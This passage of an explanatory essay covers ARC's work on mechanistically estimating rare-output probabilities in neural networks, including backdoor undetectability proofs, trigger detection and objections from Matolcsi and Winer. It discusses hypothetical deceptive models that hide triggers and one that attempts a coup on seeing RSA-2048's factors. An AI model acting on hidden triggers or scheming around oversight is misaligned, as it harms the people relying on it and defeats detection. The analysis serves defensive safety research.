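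ARC wants to replace KL divergence with a measure that gives more weight to differences affecting the probability of catastrophe, but in 2024 it called defining that measure a major open question. Its 2026 work on random products offers a partial answer. At each projection step, the estimator keeps the information most useful for the rest of the computation, rather than the information that best describes the current state. The estimator can calculate what will be useful because the remaining factors are drawn at random from a known distribution. But usefulness is again an average over that distribution, so the estimator could still drop a direction that matters only to a few unusual factors.

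### The same computation in two layers

Modeling a network layer by layer can lose some correlations, even if the model of each layer looks reasonable. ARC gives an example with two layers and a complicated, seemingly random function h that returns 0 on half of all inputs and 1 on the other half. The first layer takes an input x and passes on x and y = h(x). The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if it equals y. The two values always match, so the network always outputs 1.

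A layer-by-layer estimator puts the probability at 0.5. After the first layer, its model includes the fact that y is 1 half the time but is too simple to represent how y depends on x, so it treats them as independent. At the second layer, it treats h(x) as a new coin flip, which matches y half the time. If the network required 20 such comparisons, each with a different function, to all match, the estimate would be 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, for something that always happens. This is a simple form of the worry about repeated factorization checks raised in the comments on ARC's post.

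Tracking more cumulants helps only if h is simple. Suppose h is the product of ten independent inputs, each +1 or −1. Any ten of these eleven variables are independent, so the dependence between h and the inputs doesn't appear in any cumulant that involves only ten of them. It first appears in an eleventh-order cumulant, far beyond the third or fourth order that the experiments used.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes having the estimator detect that both layers perform similar computations. The estimator could then treat h(x) as a single coin flip that both layers use, which gives the correct answer of 1. This would not require identifying what h is for or calculating any of its values. However, the estimator would have to compare parts of the network that might be many layers apart, so it could no longer summarize one layer, discard how that layer was computed, and move on to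 the next. In a 2026 post, ARC makes a related point about dividing a network into neurons. Each neuron is simple enough to analyze alone, but deception would depend on how neurons interact, so the pieces of a good decomposition must be independent as well as simple.

Modeling all the layers at once creates another difficulty. If the model allows combinations of activations that no input could produce, a network that includes checks on its own computations will appear to fail some checks that it always passes. Restricting the model to combinations that real inputs produce makes it equivalent to a distribution over inputs, which rules out some reasonable estimates. In ARC's example, a function is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or to be 1 on exactly one of N inputs, and finding out which is too hard. A reasonable estimate of how often it returns 1 is 1/(2N). But if the function is 0 everywhere,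 every distribution over inputs gives a probability of exactly 0, so an estimator restricted to such distributions can't return 1/(2N).

For these reasons, ARC calls layer-by-layer modeling fundamentally flawed, despite using it to introduce the problem. It suggests tracking statistics such as averages and correlations without requiring that any single distribution have all of them. Cumulant propagation already drops this requirement, since it can keep a nonzero third-order cumulant while setting every higher one to zero, a combination no real distribution has. But it still works through the network one layer at a time, and if h is complicated enough, its estimate will also be 0.5.

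## How much of a trained network must be understood to match sampling?

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks, but the argument is about trained networks, which contain learned structure. ARC's matching sampling principle covers trained networks too. It limits the length of the network description the estimator may receive and sets how accurate its estimates must be.

### The principle

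The Alignment Research Center states the principle in *Competing with sampling*. The paper considers a network M with parameters θ and a two-part input, so that its output is M_θ(c, x). For each context c, the quantity to estimate is the network's average output over random values of x. For example, c might be a customer's account history and x the customer's next message. The estimator must work out the average output for any history it receives.

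According to the principle, every architecture M has an estimator G that works as follows. For every θ there is some advice π, no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every error tolerance ε > 0:

1. G takes no longer than a constant times the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. G's squared error, averaged over random contexts, satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
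3. G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error of averaging 1/ε² random samples. G can therefore run for about as long as sampling and must be at least as accurate. The advice can be as large as the network and doesn't have to be human-readable.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose a rough calculation puts a network's average output at 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator must return 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the network's known structure connects those 100 inputs to the others. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, but the estimator can't return 1 without it.

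The context c prevents the advice from simply being the network's average output, which the estimator would copy. The advice is fixed before c is drawn at random, so it would have to store a separate answer for each context. A context of only 50 bits has about 10¹⁵ possible values, a thousand times the number of parameters in a trillion-parameter network. The error condition is averaged over contexts instead of applying to each one, because c could itself encode a program with its own hidden structure, which advice written beforehand could not describe.

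The principle is bold. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* points out that, if it is true, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of each network's strategy. The basic version of the principle in *Competing with sampling* leaves open how anyone would find the advice.

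### Structure in the advice, randomness in the rest

ARC's reason is that a large deviation from a naive estimate must have a cause, which the advice can describe. Its example is a circuit that takes 100 input bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple gate-by-gate calculation gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 random inputs would be enough to detect the difference. The difference can't be luck, because the average of 2¹⁰⁰ coin flips would typically differ from 0.5 by only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

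One possible cause of error is that several gates use the same input. In the circuit "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)", multiplying the probabilities of the two inner gates gives 1/16, but the right answer is 1/8 because both gates depend on x₂. Advice about the shared input corrects the estimate without running the circuit.

Alternatively, only the first 10 bits might affect the output, which leaves 1,024 distinct cases. The average of 1,024 coin flips typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.016, so an average of 0.49 is unremarkable. The advice includes the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, but not the number 0.49, which has no explanation beyond the 1,024 individual outputs. The estimator runs the circuit on all 1,024 cases and gets the exact average.

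If there is only time for 512 runs, the estimator checks 512 cases and counts each of the others as one half. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. This improvement is not dramatic, which is why ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimators can match sampling in general.

Step 3 of the argument requires the estimator to model every pathway, but the estimator in this example doesn't model why any of the 1,024 cases comes out as it does. It only needs the regularity that reduces 2¹⁰⁰ inputs to 1,024 cases, and it treats everything else as random until it has checked. *Estimating the expected output* proposes a similar approach for partly trained networks, in which the weights are treated as the sum of a random component and a structured component that training selected because it lowers the loss.

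Nobody knows what form the advice should take for a real network. Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center, speaking for himself in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, suggests some form of compression. Compressibility is usually measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Random noise has the highest possible Kolmogorov complexity, although it contains nothing to understand. A related measure, sophistication, counts only the part of the description that specifies a class in which the object is typical, and leaves out the rest as noise.

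Winer's example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without any training data. A short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, determines every weight. But that program takes as long to run as the original training. Winer imagines advice as a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. He calls these thoughts half-baked and says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. He adds that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

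### Matching sampling on rare events

Matching sampling is a very low standard for rare events. Suppose an output has probability p = 10⁻⁹ and the budget is N = 65,536 runs, as in Wu and Hilton's experiments. The typical error of sampling is √(p/N), or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is over 100 times the probability. An estimator that always returns zero is off by only 10⁻⁹, so it matches sampling here, as it does whenever p is below 1/N.

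This also shows that an estimator can match sampling while ignoring part of a network. If an estimator leaves out one pathway, which contributes q to the tail probability p, and gets everything else right, its squared error is q². When q is at most 1/N, q² ≤ q/N ≤ p/N, which is no more than the squared error of sampling. With a budget of N runs, an estimator can therefore match sampling without modeling a pathway that matters on fewer than one input in N, even though low-probability estimation is supposed to catch such pathways.

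However, the principle requires more than this. The advice π comes before the error tolerance, so the same π must work for every budget. In N = 10¹² runs, an event with probability 10⁻⁹ would occur about 1,000 times, and sampling would measure its frequency to within about 3%, so an estimator that returned zero would fail. Either the advice must describe the pathway, or the estimator must find it in the time a trillion runs take.

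If the advice does describe the pathway, the estimator can use that description at small budgets too, and do far better than sampling. In Hilton's example, three neurons cause harm only when they all fire, and the advice would include this fact. If they fire independently, the estimator only has to multiply their three probabilities. ARC hopes for this kind of result, and expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would substantially outperform it on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

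But if the estimator finds the pathway only by a long search, the principle could be true without helping to estimate tail probabilities with a practical amount of compute. The principle's error condition also averages over contexts. If a password is part of c instead of x, an estimator could be completely wrong about the one context in a billion that contains it, with almost no effect on its average error.

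### Three small trained networks

ARC has tried to match sampling on the tiny trained networks in *AlgZoo*. The Alignment Research Center has spent longest on a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. The network reads the numbers one at a time and updates its hidden neurons h by the rule

h_{t+1} = ReLU(W_hh h_t + W_hi x_t),

starting from zero. A last matrix then turns the hidden neurons into a score for each position, and the highest score is the network's answer. The numbers are independent draws from a standard bell curve, and the goal is to deduce the network's accuracy from its weights.

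**The 10-parameter network** has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and the right answer is the position of the smaller one. The difference between its two scores is linear on each of six wedges that meet at the origin, and always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ with both coefficients positive. In four of the wedges, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that the network is always right there.

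In the remaining two, a perfect network would have equal coefficients. The trained network's coefficients differ by about one part in 2,048, which tilts its decision boundary slightly away from the line x₀ = x₁. The network makes mistakes in the two thin slivers between its boundary and that line. The slivers together make up 1/(2π × 2,048) of a full circle, so the error rate should be about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. This estimate took a handful of arithmetic operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to get a comparable one.

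The 32-parameter network has four hidden neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Even for a network this small, checking every linear region takes too much work to count as a good explanation. The researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks, and produced two estimates of the network's accuracy that use different amounts of computation. Because an estimate for a single network might be close by luck, they added noise to the weights many times and compared the method's estimates with the accuracy of each altered network. The method roughly matched sampling.

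**The 432-parameter network** has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The number of linear regions can grow exponentially with the length of the list, so the researchers looked for neurons with recognizable jobs instead. They found five:

- Neuron 2 holds approximately the largest number so far, leaving out the latest one (or zero, if all of them are negative).
- Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raises that maximum.
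- Neurons 1, 6 and 7 each compare the latest number with a maximum. For neuron 7 the maximum covers every number so far, while neurons 1 and 6 each leave one recent number out.

Most of the other 11 neurons have many more strong connections, and the approximation errors grow as the neurons get more complex. The researchers used the idea of leaving out one number at a time to build their own network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy. They therefore understood the task well enough to build a more accurate network than the trained one, but they still could not deduce the trained network's 95.3% accuracy from its weights.

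ARC challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network, and said it would consider success a major breakthrough. In the comments, one reader fitted a formula to the activity of four neurons, using the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variance. Another reader found that the hidden state follows a spiral over time, and that the last matrix converts the angle along the spiral into a position. Removing almost any neuron badly hurt the accuracy. When someone asked whether this could become an estimate of the accuracy, with correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed, the second reader reported getting close but did not give an estimate. Later in 2026, ARC still described explaining the *AlgZoo* models as a future milestone. AIcrowd calls methods for trained networks the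 ultimate goal of its contest with ARC, and "remarkably hard".

These results concern accuracy, not tail probabilities. The error rate of the 10-parameter network comes closest to a tail probability, but its errors come from a slightly wrong slope in the mechanism the network uses on every input, not from a separate mechanism that activates only on rare inputs. The 432-parameter network makes mistakes on 4.7% of its inputs, and about 2,000 random runs would measure that rate to within 10% of its value. If no mechanistic method can match sampling even on this network, mechanistically estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ in a language model looks very far off.

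Estimating an accuracy of 95.3% requires tracking many small interactions on ordinary inputs, and the errors add up. A rough estimate of a tail probability, by contrast, might require modeling only one dominant pathway, but it would still require working out how often the pathway's signal reaches the output despite those interactions.

### Full understanding is a higher standard

ARC also has a stricter standard, called surprise accounting. It adds up, in bits, the surprise of the coincidences an explanation relies on and the surprise that remains in the network's behavior given the explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is as low as the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the network.

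The total for the 10-parameter network is about 40 bits: 14 from checking the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 from comparing coefficients in four wedges, and 22 from the near-equality in the other two. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the optimization that training applied, and considers the network fully understood. It is less sure about the 32-parameter network. For practical purposes, ARC looks at accuracy for a given amount of computation, and it generally considers matching sampling easier than full understanding.

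The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives an example of why estimating a tail probability may require more than a partial explanation. A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates takes eight input bits and always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, this behavior has 256 bits of surprise, one for each possible input. The table compares successively better explanations, and its last column gives the probability of FALSE that each one implies.

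| What the explanation includes | Bits in the explanation | Total surprise | Estimated chance of FALSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 bits | 50% |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 107.25 bits | 25% |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 107.17 bits | 22% |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 23 bits | 0% |

The true probability of FALSE is zero, because the bottom half of the circuit exactly negates the top half, so at least one of the two is always TRUE. With 16 of the 23 bits of explanation, the estimate is still 22%. Sampling does much better, since 100 random inputs with no FALSE suggest a probability below about 3%. The estimate became accurate only when the explanation covered every gate, which is consistent with the argument's second step. But the full explanation repeats one pattern, so it is far shorter than a list of what the circuit does on each input.

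### When training picks the weights

Random networks are easier partly because their low-order cumulants are usually the largest, so an estimator can drop the rest. Training can break this pattern even in a network with one hidden layer.

ARC studied such networks in 2025. The hidden layer is very wide and its incoming weights are random, but its outgoing weights v are trained. These weights combine the hidden neurons into a single value f(x), to which the network applies a final activation function. A wide enough layer can approximate almost any function of the inputs, so a suitable v can make f depend mainly on a product of many inputs. That dependence would appear mostly in a high-order cumulant, as with the product of ten inputs described earlier, so ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work for the worst choices of v.

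Its alternative first approximates f by a polynomial in the inputs and puts the polynomial's coefficients into the advice. It then calculates the mean, variance and higher cumulants of f from those coefficients, which is enough to work out the average output. With 100 inputs, the table of third-degree coefficients has a million entries, so it would fit into the advice for a network with a million hidden neurons. These coefficients describe what all the hidden neurons compute together, so the estimator never has to examine the neurons one by one.

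The second stage is unfinished. Each cumulant is an infinite sum of products of these tables, and unless the hidden layer is enormously wide compared with the input, there isn't time to add up enough terms by brute force. ARC was looking for ways to identify and drop negligible terms.

Dropping small terms could cause large errors in tail estimates. For example, let each input be +1 or −1, and let f be a password check that outputs 1 if 30 particular inputs are all +1 and 0 otherwise. As a polynomial, f is the product of (1 + xᵢ)/2 over those 30 inputs, which expands into about a billion terms, each with a coefficient of about one in a billion. Most of these terms have a high degree, so a method that keeps only large or low-degree terms would miss the password. The password takes just 30 bits to describe, but the advice would have to contain it in that compact form rather than as polynomial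 terms.

*Estimating the expected output* also describes a small experiment on a network that changes during training. It used cumulant propagation to train a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide, both with four hidden layers. Each training step estimated the loss from the weights alone and adjusted the weights to reduce it. This worked well, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples. The paper suggests that the estimates got worse as the network moved away from random weights, and it describes learned networks as a key challenge.

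### What to spend the explanation on

Even if good advice exists for every network, a search still has to find it. When Matolcsi worked at ARC, the plan was to define a measure of how good an explanation is, then have an automated search improve the explanation within a compute budget, set as a percentage of the compute used for training. A network has endless facts that the search could explain, and the budget has to go to the very few that matter for safety, a problem Matolcsi calls capacity allocation.

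In one of his examples, a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting them. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would seem better than one that merely listed them. But a search rewarded for finding such connections could use its whole budget deriving physics that the model never learned, and this could take arbitrarily long. If the search can instead leave facts unexplained, it might leave "the model behaves well when asked to" unexplained, just as it does the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack".

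The difficulty is greater for a rarely used pathway, because any measure based on how well an explanation accounts for typical behavior gives almost no credit for describing that pathway, just as KL divergence gives almost no credit for the "lethality" feature. One solution ARC considered was to attach the catastrophe detector to the model and explain only why the detector so rarely fires. The search could then work backward from the detector to the parts of the model that affect it. Matolcsi thinks this might make the problem easier in theory, but says ARC had no actual plan for sending the signal back through the detector.

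A defender of the plan replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. Gradient descent determines which facts a network memorizes and which it derives from general rules by reducing the loss, without anyone specifying the split. A suitable loss for explanations could do the same, so that an explanation would treat something as a basic fact only if the model does. Deception would not be treated as a basic fact, because a deceptive model reaches its behavior by reasoning.

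Matolcsi objected that gradient descent gives capacity to whatever improves performance, and scheming may not affect performance. The search would still have to explain scheming reliably, while giving no capacity to everything else that is equally irrelevant to performance. This objection is strong when the scheme depends on a small switch that training never tests. It is weaker when the model uses the same planning on ordinary tasks, because an explanation of the model's performance would then have to include the planning.

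In 2026, ARC instead said that its newer plan doesn't seem to need capacity allocation for the network itself. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC wants a single piece of advice with roughly a trillion parameters that would help answer typical questions about the network, rather than explain one chosen behavior. The advice would leave out unstructured details, and a very specific question that takes n bits to state may require another n bits of advice. ARC still has to decide which facts about the outside world to include. It wants to learn those needed to predict the model's loss, reasoning that the model could not have learned more than that.

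This answer depends on the limit in the matching sampling principle, which allows the advice to be about as long as the network. ARC thinks this is enough space because it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have much more structure than its own size. If so, the advice has room for rare pathways as well as common ones. But the search for advice may not find a rare pathway, and it still needs some signal that the pathway is worth recording. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it very likely that good explanations exist for whatever a network computes, but he gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the network.

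## What if a pathway cannot be found, or its probability cannot be computed?

An estimate of a tail probability can be wrong even if it is based on the entire network. The pathway to the rare output may be visible but too hard to analyze, or someone may have deliberately hidden it.

### A visible pathway with an unknown probability

The Alignment Research Center imagines an AI system that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a particular 3-CNF, one of the lists of three-condition clauses described earlier. A small ReLU network can check this formula. For each clause, one unit computes ReLU(1 − a − b − c), where a, b and c are each 1 if their condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The unit outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise. A final unit subtracts all these outputs from 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 1 if no clause fails and 0 otherwise.

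Anyone can read the formula off this network's weights, which leaves nothing to discover about how it works. But its tail probability over random bits is the share of inputs that satisfy the formula, which is intractable to compute in general. Even deciding whether that share is zero is a hard problem, known as 3-SAT. An efficient method for 3-SAT would also solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most researchers believe no such method exists. An estimator that was always within some finite factor of the true probability would return zero exactly when no input satisfies the formula, so it would solve 3-SAT.

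Sampling can still measure the probability to within a percentage point, but a tiny probability can be much smaller than that error. The Karp–Luby method doesn't help either, because it needs inputs that produce the output. Here all the clauses must hold at once, and finding even one such input may be infeasible.

The weak reading of the argument is that nobody can guarantee the accuracy of an estimator that skips some mechanisms. But modeling every mechanism is not always enough for a guarantee either, because in this network nobody can guarantee the accuracy of an efficient estimator even if it models them all.

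### When to treat a formula as random

ARC's default estimate treats the clauses as independent, which gives (7/8)^C for C clauses. One of its examples has five variables and three clauses:

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅).

Of the 32 possible inputs, 20 satisfy this formula, or 62.5%. The default estimate is (7/8)³, or about 67%.

The estimate is reasonable for a randomly chosen formula. A clause with randomly chosen signs fails on any given input with probability 1/8, so the estimate is exactly right on average over such formulas.

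An estimate can be right on average without being right for any single formula. With 100 variables and 600 clauses, the default estimate is 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵. The smallest possible probability above zero is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, which is about 50,000 times larger. Since the estimate is right on average, at most about one in 50,000 of these formulas can have a satisfying input, and the true probability for the rest is zero.

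The default can fail badly if training selected the formula. Suppose a formula has 200 clauses, and each of ten variables appears without "not" in a different 20 of them. The default estimate is 2.5 × 10⁻¹². But every clause holds whenever all ten variables are true, which happens on one input in 1,024. The true probability is therefore at least about 400 million times the default estimate.

An estimator can detect this kind of selection by counting how often each variable appears with and without "not". ARC suggests using linear regression to combine this evidence across all the variables. This reduces the average squared error, although the resulting estimate can be below zero or above one.

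Other kinds of selection may be much harder to notice. Someone could pick a secret input and then choose 600 clauses that it satisfies. The true probability would be at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 50,000 times the default, but perhaps no one else could find the input.

### A sensible estimate that is never the true value

ARC's function is a simpler version of the same problem. It is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or 1 on exactly one of N inputs, so the true probability of a 1 is either 0 or 1/N. If nobody can tell which, guessing either value gives an average squared error of 1/(2N²). The estimate 1/(2N) is always wrong, but its squared error is always 1/(4N²), half as large.

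Such estimates become more useful when a network contains many uncertain pathways. Suppose it has 1,000 of these functions, each with its own possible trigger, and no two triggers coincide. The estimates add up to 500/N. If the functions are independent, about 500 of them have a trigger, give or take 16, so the total is typically within about 3% of the true value. If one hidden fact determines whether all or none of them have triggers, the true total is either 0 or 1000/N, and adding up the estimates doesn't reduce the relative error.

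An estimator can therefore account for a pathway without determining whether the pathway exists. It needs a fair estimate of the pathway's expected contribution and information about which uncertainties different pathways share.

### Behavior hidden on purpose

Cryptography provides harder cases, because an attacker can make a network look random when it isn't. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor even from someone who has the full weights and the training data. A person with a secret key can change the model's output by slightly altering any input. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one without the key. The proof covers certain simple models and depends on standard cryptographic assumptions.

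The proof rules out any efficient estimator that reliably gives different answers for the backdoored and honest models, because such an estimator could be used to tell them apart. Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that backdoored inputs must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data, or accuracy tests would reveal the backdoor. Overlooking these inputs therefore adds very little to the absolute error over ordinary inputs, but the estimate becomes dangerous when someone with the key supplies the inputs.

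*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended this work to a restricted class of deep networks. The backdoor gives the trainer pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody could reliably tell from the weights whether a trainer had planted a backdoor, because the backdoored and honest training procedures produce almost the same distribution of networks.

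This result is in one respect better for estimation than the 2022 result, though it sounds worse. If the distributions of honest and backdoored networks are almost the same, so are their distributions of tail probabilities. An estimator that usually works on honest networks would therefore usually work on backdoored ones too, even if the tampering can't be detected. The honest networks also contain such pairs of inputs, and the malicious trainer's only advantage is knowing where some of them are.

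Results like these hold only if their assumptions do. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Bogdanov and colleagues base the security of their backdoors on the same assumption as those standards, that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Anthropic also released four papers on lattice cryptography. According to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), one describes a possible attack by future quantum computers, and the other three support the security of lattice-based systems.

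### Catching a trigger when it arrives

Recognizing a trigger in a particular input may be easier than predicting how often triggers will occur. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this problem as a game:

1. An attacker chooses an input distribution and an original function f.
2. Chance selects a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that differs from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
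4. A defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must tell which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win with high confidence if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of functions is. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters. The defender trains several new models on small samples of the function's behavior and takes the majority vote of their outputs. If the result differs from the function's output on the given input, that input is probably the trigger.

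An efficient defender can also win if the functions are easy to learn from examples. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against every circuit of reasonable size, and these circuits are about as expressive as neural networks.

Decision trees are an encouraging exception. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth d with probability 2⁻ᵈ, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most one random input in two million reaches a leaf deeper than level 30. If a backdoor changes very few answers, its trigger must reach a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one. A randomly chosen trigger rarely reaches a deep leaf in the original, so the defender can flag any input that reaches a very deep leaf in the tree being checked. This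 requires running the tree once, without knowing what the input bits mean.

The same idea does not transfer easily to other functions. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, whose output differs from that of a much simpler formula on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate in Read's formula receives every possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so no gate behaves unusually on that one input. A rarely used pathway can therefore consist entirely of frequently used parts. In this case, rewriting the formula exposes the rare condition.

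The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* warns against applying the game too directly to deceptive models. The majority vote works partly because the trigger is chosen at random. A deceptive model would choose its trigger by reasoning, and new models trained in the same way might become deceptive too.

### Competing with the training process

ARC responds to the hardness results by requiring an estimator only to be competitive with the process that produced the network, not to succeed on every possible network. If training, an efficient process, selected a formula with unusually many satisfying inputs, it must have had information that distinguishes this formula from a random one. ARC hopes to start with the estimate for a random network and update it during training, using all the information that goes into the weights.

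In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turns this hope into a "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle. ARC conjectures that every training algorithm T has an explaining algorithm E that receives the same random seed and takes at most a constant times as long. While T produces the weights, E produces advice that should let a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as sampling, on average over random seeds. If E takes as long as T, the two together use twice the compute of ordinary training, which ARC considers a small increase for avoiding catastrophe.

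In the example with 600 clauses and a secret input, whoever chose the clauses had to know that input. An algorithm with access to the selection process could record the input in 100 bits of advice, and the estimator would then return at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the clauses were chosen at random, there was no such information to record, and the default estimate is appropriate.

Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center believes that watching training is necessary, because analyzing a finished network could be hopeless if its weights were obfuscated. He also wants the advice to include every fact the model learns. For example, a model might learn that some chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer. The estimator would then have that fact when estimating the probability that the model's recommendations cause a catastrophe. The theory of backdoors offers some support for this plan,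 because in the impossibility proof by Christiano and colleagues, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger.

The estimator would have to accept the explaining algorithm's advice without verifying it. Suppose training tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. The explaining algorithm can record that this happened, but it can't give a short proof based on the weights. Verifying such claims would multiply the estimator's running time by roughly the number of parameters, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

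The "train and explain" conjecture also doesn't cover every attacker, because its guarantee is an average over honestly chosen random seeds. In the strongest result of Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker follows the normal training algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers, so an explaining algorithm run alongside the training would detect nothing unusual. A developer who downloads finished weights has no access to the training process at all. ARC's reply is therefore better suited to deception that arises in a developer's own training than to sabotage by a supplier.

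A narrower result supports the idea that a process similar to training can recover whatever training can put into a network. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which show whether each input should set off the backdoor. Such a backdoor works only if the model learns the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labeled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too.

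Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. But the defender received examples of triggers. A tail estimator normally wouldn't have these, though an algorithm that had access to the poisoned training would.

ARC still has no explaining algorithm for a realistic network. It believes it can learn the advice alongside gradient descent for the wide one-hidden-layer networks described earlier, but the estimator for them is unfinished. Someone who builds a formula around a secret input knows the secret, but gradient descent makes many small changes to the weights, and nobody has shown that an algorithm can work out their combined effect in about the time that training takes.

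### What does the model know?

Matolcsi doubts that the competitive standard has a clear meaning. ARC often told him that an estimator only needs to know the probabilities "as well as the model does". He tried hard to understand this phrase while he was at ARC and still can't explain it.

In one of his examples, a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in two of 10,000 test prompts. If they are independent, all three occur together with probability (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher. The actual probability depends on how often people write prompts with all three properties, and the model's weights may contain no information about that.

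ARC holds that the estimator should find such a correlation if the model has learned it, but otherwise doesn't need information the model lacks. Matolcsi considers this standard reasonable for detecting a scheming model. He doesn't expect it to produce useful forecasts of ordinary accidents, because a model probably contains no information about how often some strange prompt will make it misbehave.

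Winer more recently described a way around part of this problem. Developers can learn about the input distribution from ordinary data, because nature, unlike the model, has not been optimized to look good to them. They would need mechanistic analysis only for the model. They could then learn how often the three properties occur together, if the data included enough prompts with all three. ARC has spent very little time on the idea.

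The "train and explain" version is also less vague, since it specifies a running time and an allowed error without referring to what anyone knows. But matching sampling is a weak requirement for rare events with any practical amount of compute, and ARC's more demanding standard is still informal. Matolcsi's objection therefore still applies to rare events, where it matters most.

### The factors of RSA-2048

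Matolcsi's next objection concerns a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, then attempts a coup. The model can check proposed factors with a single multiplication, but nobody knows how to find the right ones. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the public record for factoring such numbers reached 896 bits in September 2026 and that 2,048 bits is still out of reach for ordinary computers. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) also describes keys of 2,048 bits or more as still secure.

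A tester who included random 1,024-bit primes in the prompts would include a correct factor about once in 10³⁰⁵ attempts. Even a perfect estimator would therefore give a negligible probability of catastrophe. Matolcsi expects that training to reduce such a small probability would not change the model's plan, because other influences on training would overwhelm its effect.

ARC proposes allowing input distributions that nobody can sample from. A tester could specify "a prompt containing two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048" without knowing the numbers. Every such prompt passes the model's check, and the probability of a coup attempt over that distribution is high. Nobody can produce such a prompt to run the model on, but a mechanistic estimator might be able to estimate this probability from the description alone.

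This answers the objection for a trigger that the testers have thought of. However, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that a model might use some other cryptographic puzzle, or rely on a prediction about society that its testers could not make. The testers would then need to know what the model predicts it will see in the future. ARC plans to search for distributions on which the estimated probability is high, and this search might find the trigger by working backward from the check in the weights. Matolcsi doubts that anyone could do this search while keeping the inputs realistic, and he knows of no proposed solution.

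Checking each input as it arrives would avoid this difficulty, because the correct factors would be in the prompt. ARC's proposed method, mechanistic anomaly detection, would flag outputs that look good for an unusual reason. But Winer says nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and work on the method is mostly on hold. The objection still applies to triggers that testers can't anticipate.

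### The model's own expectation

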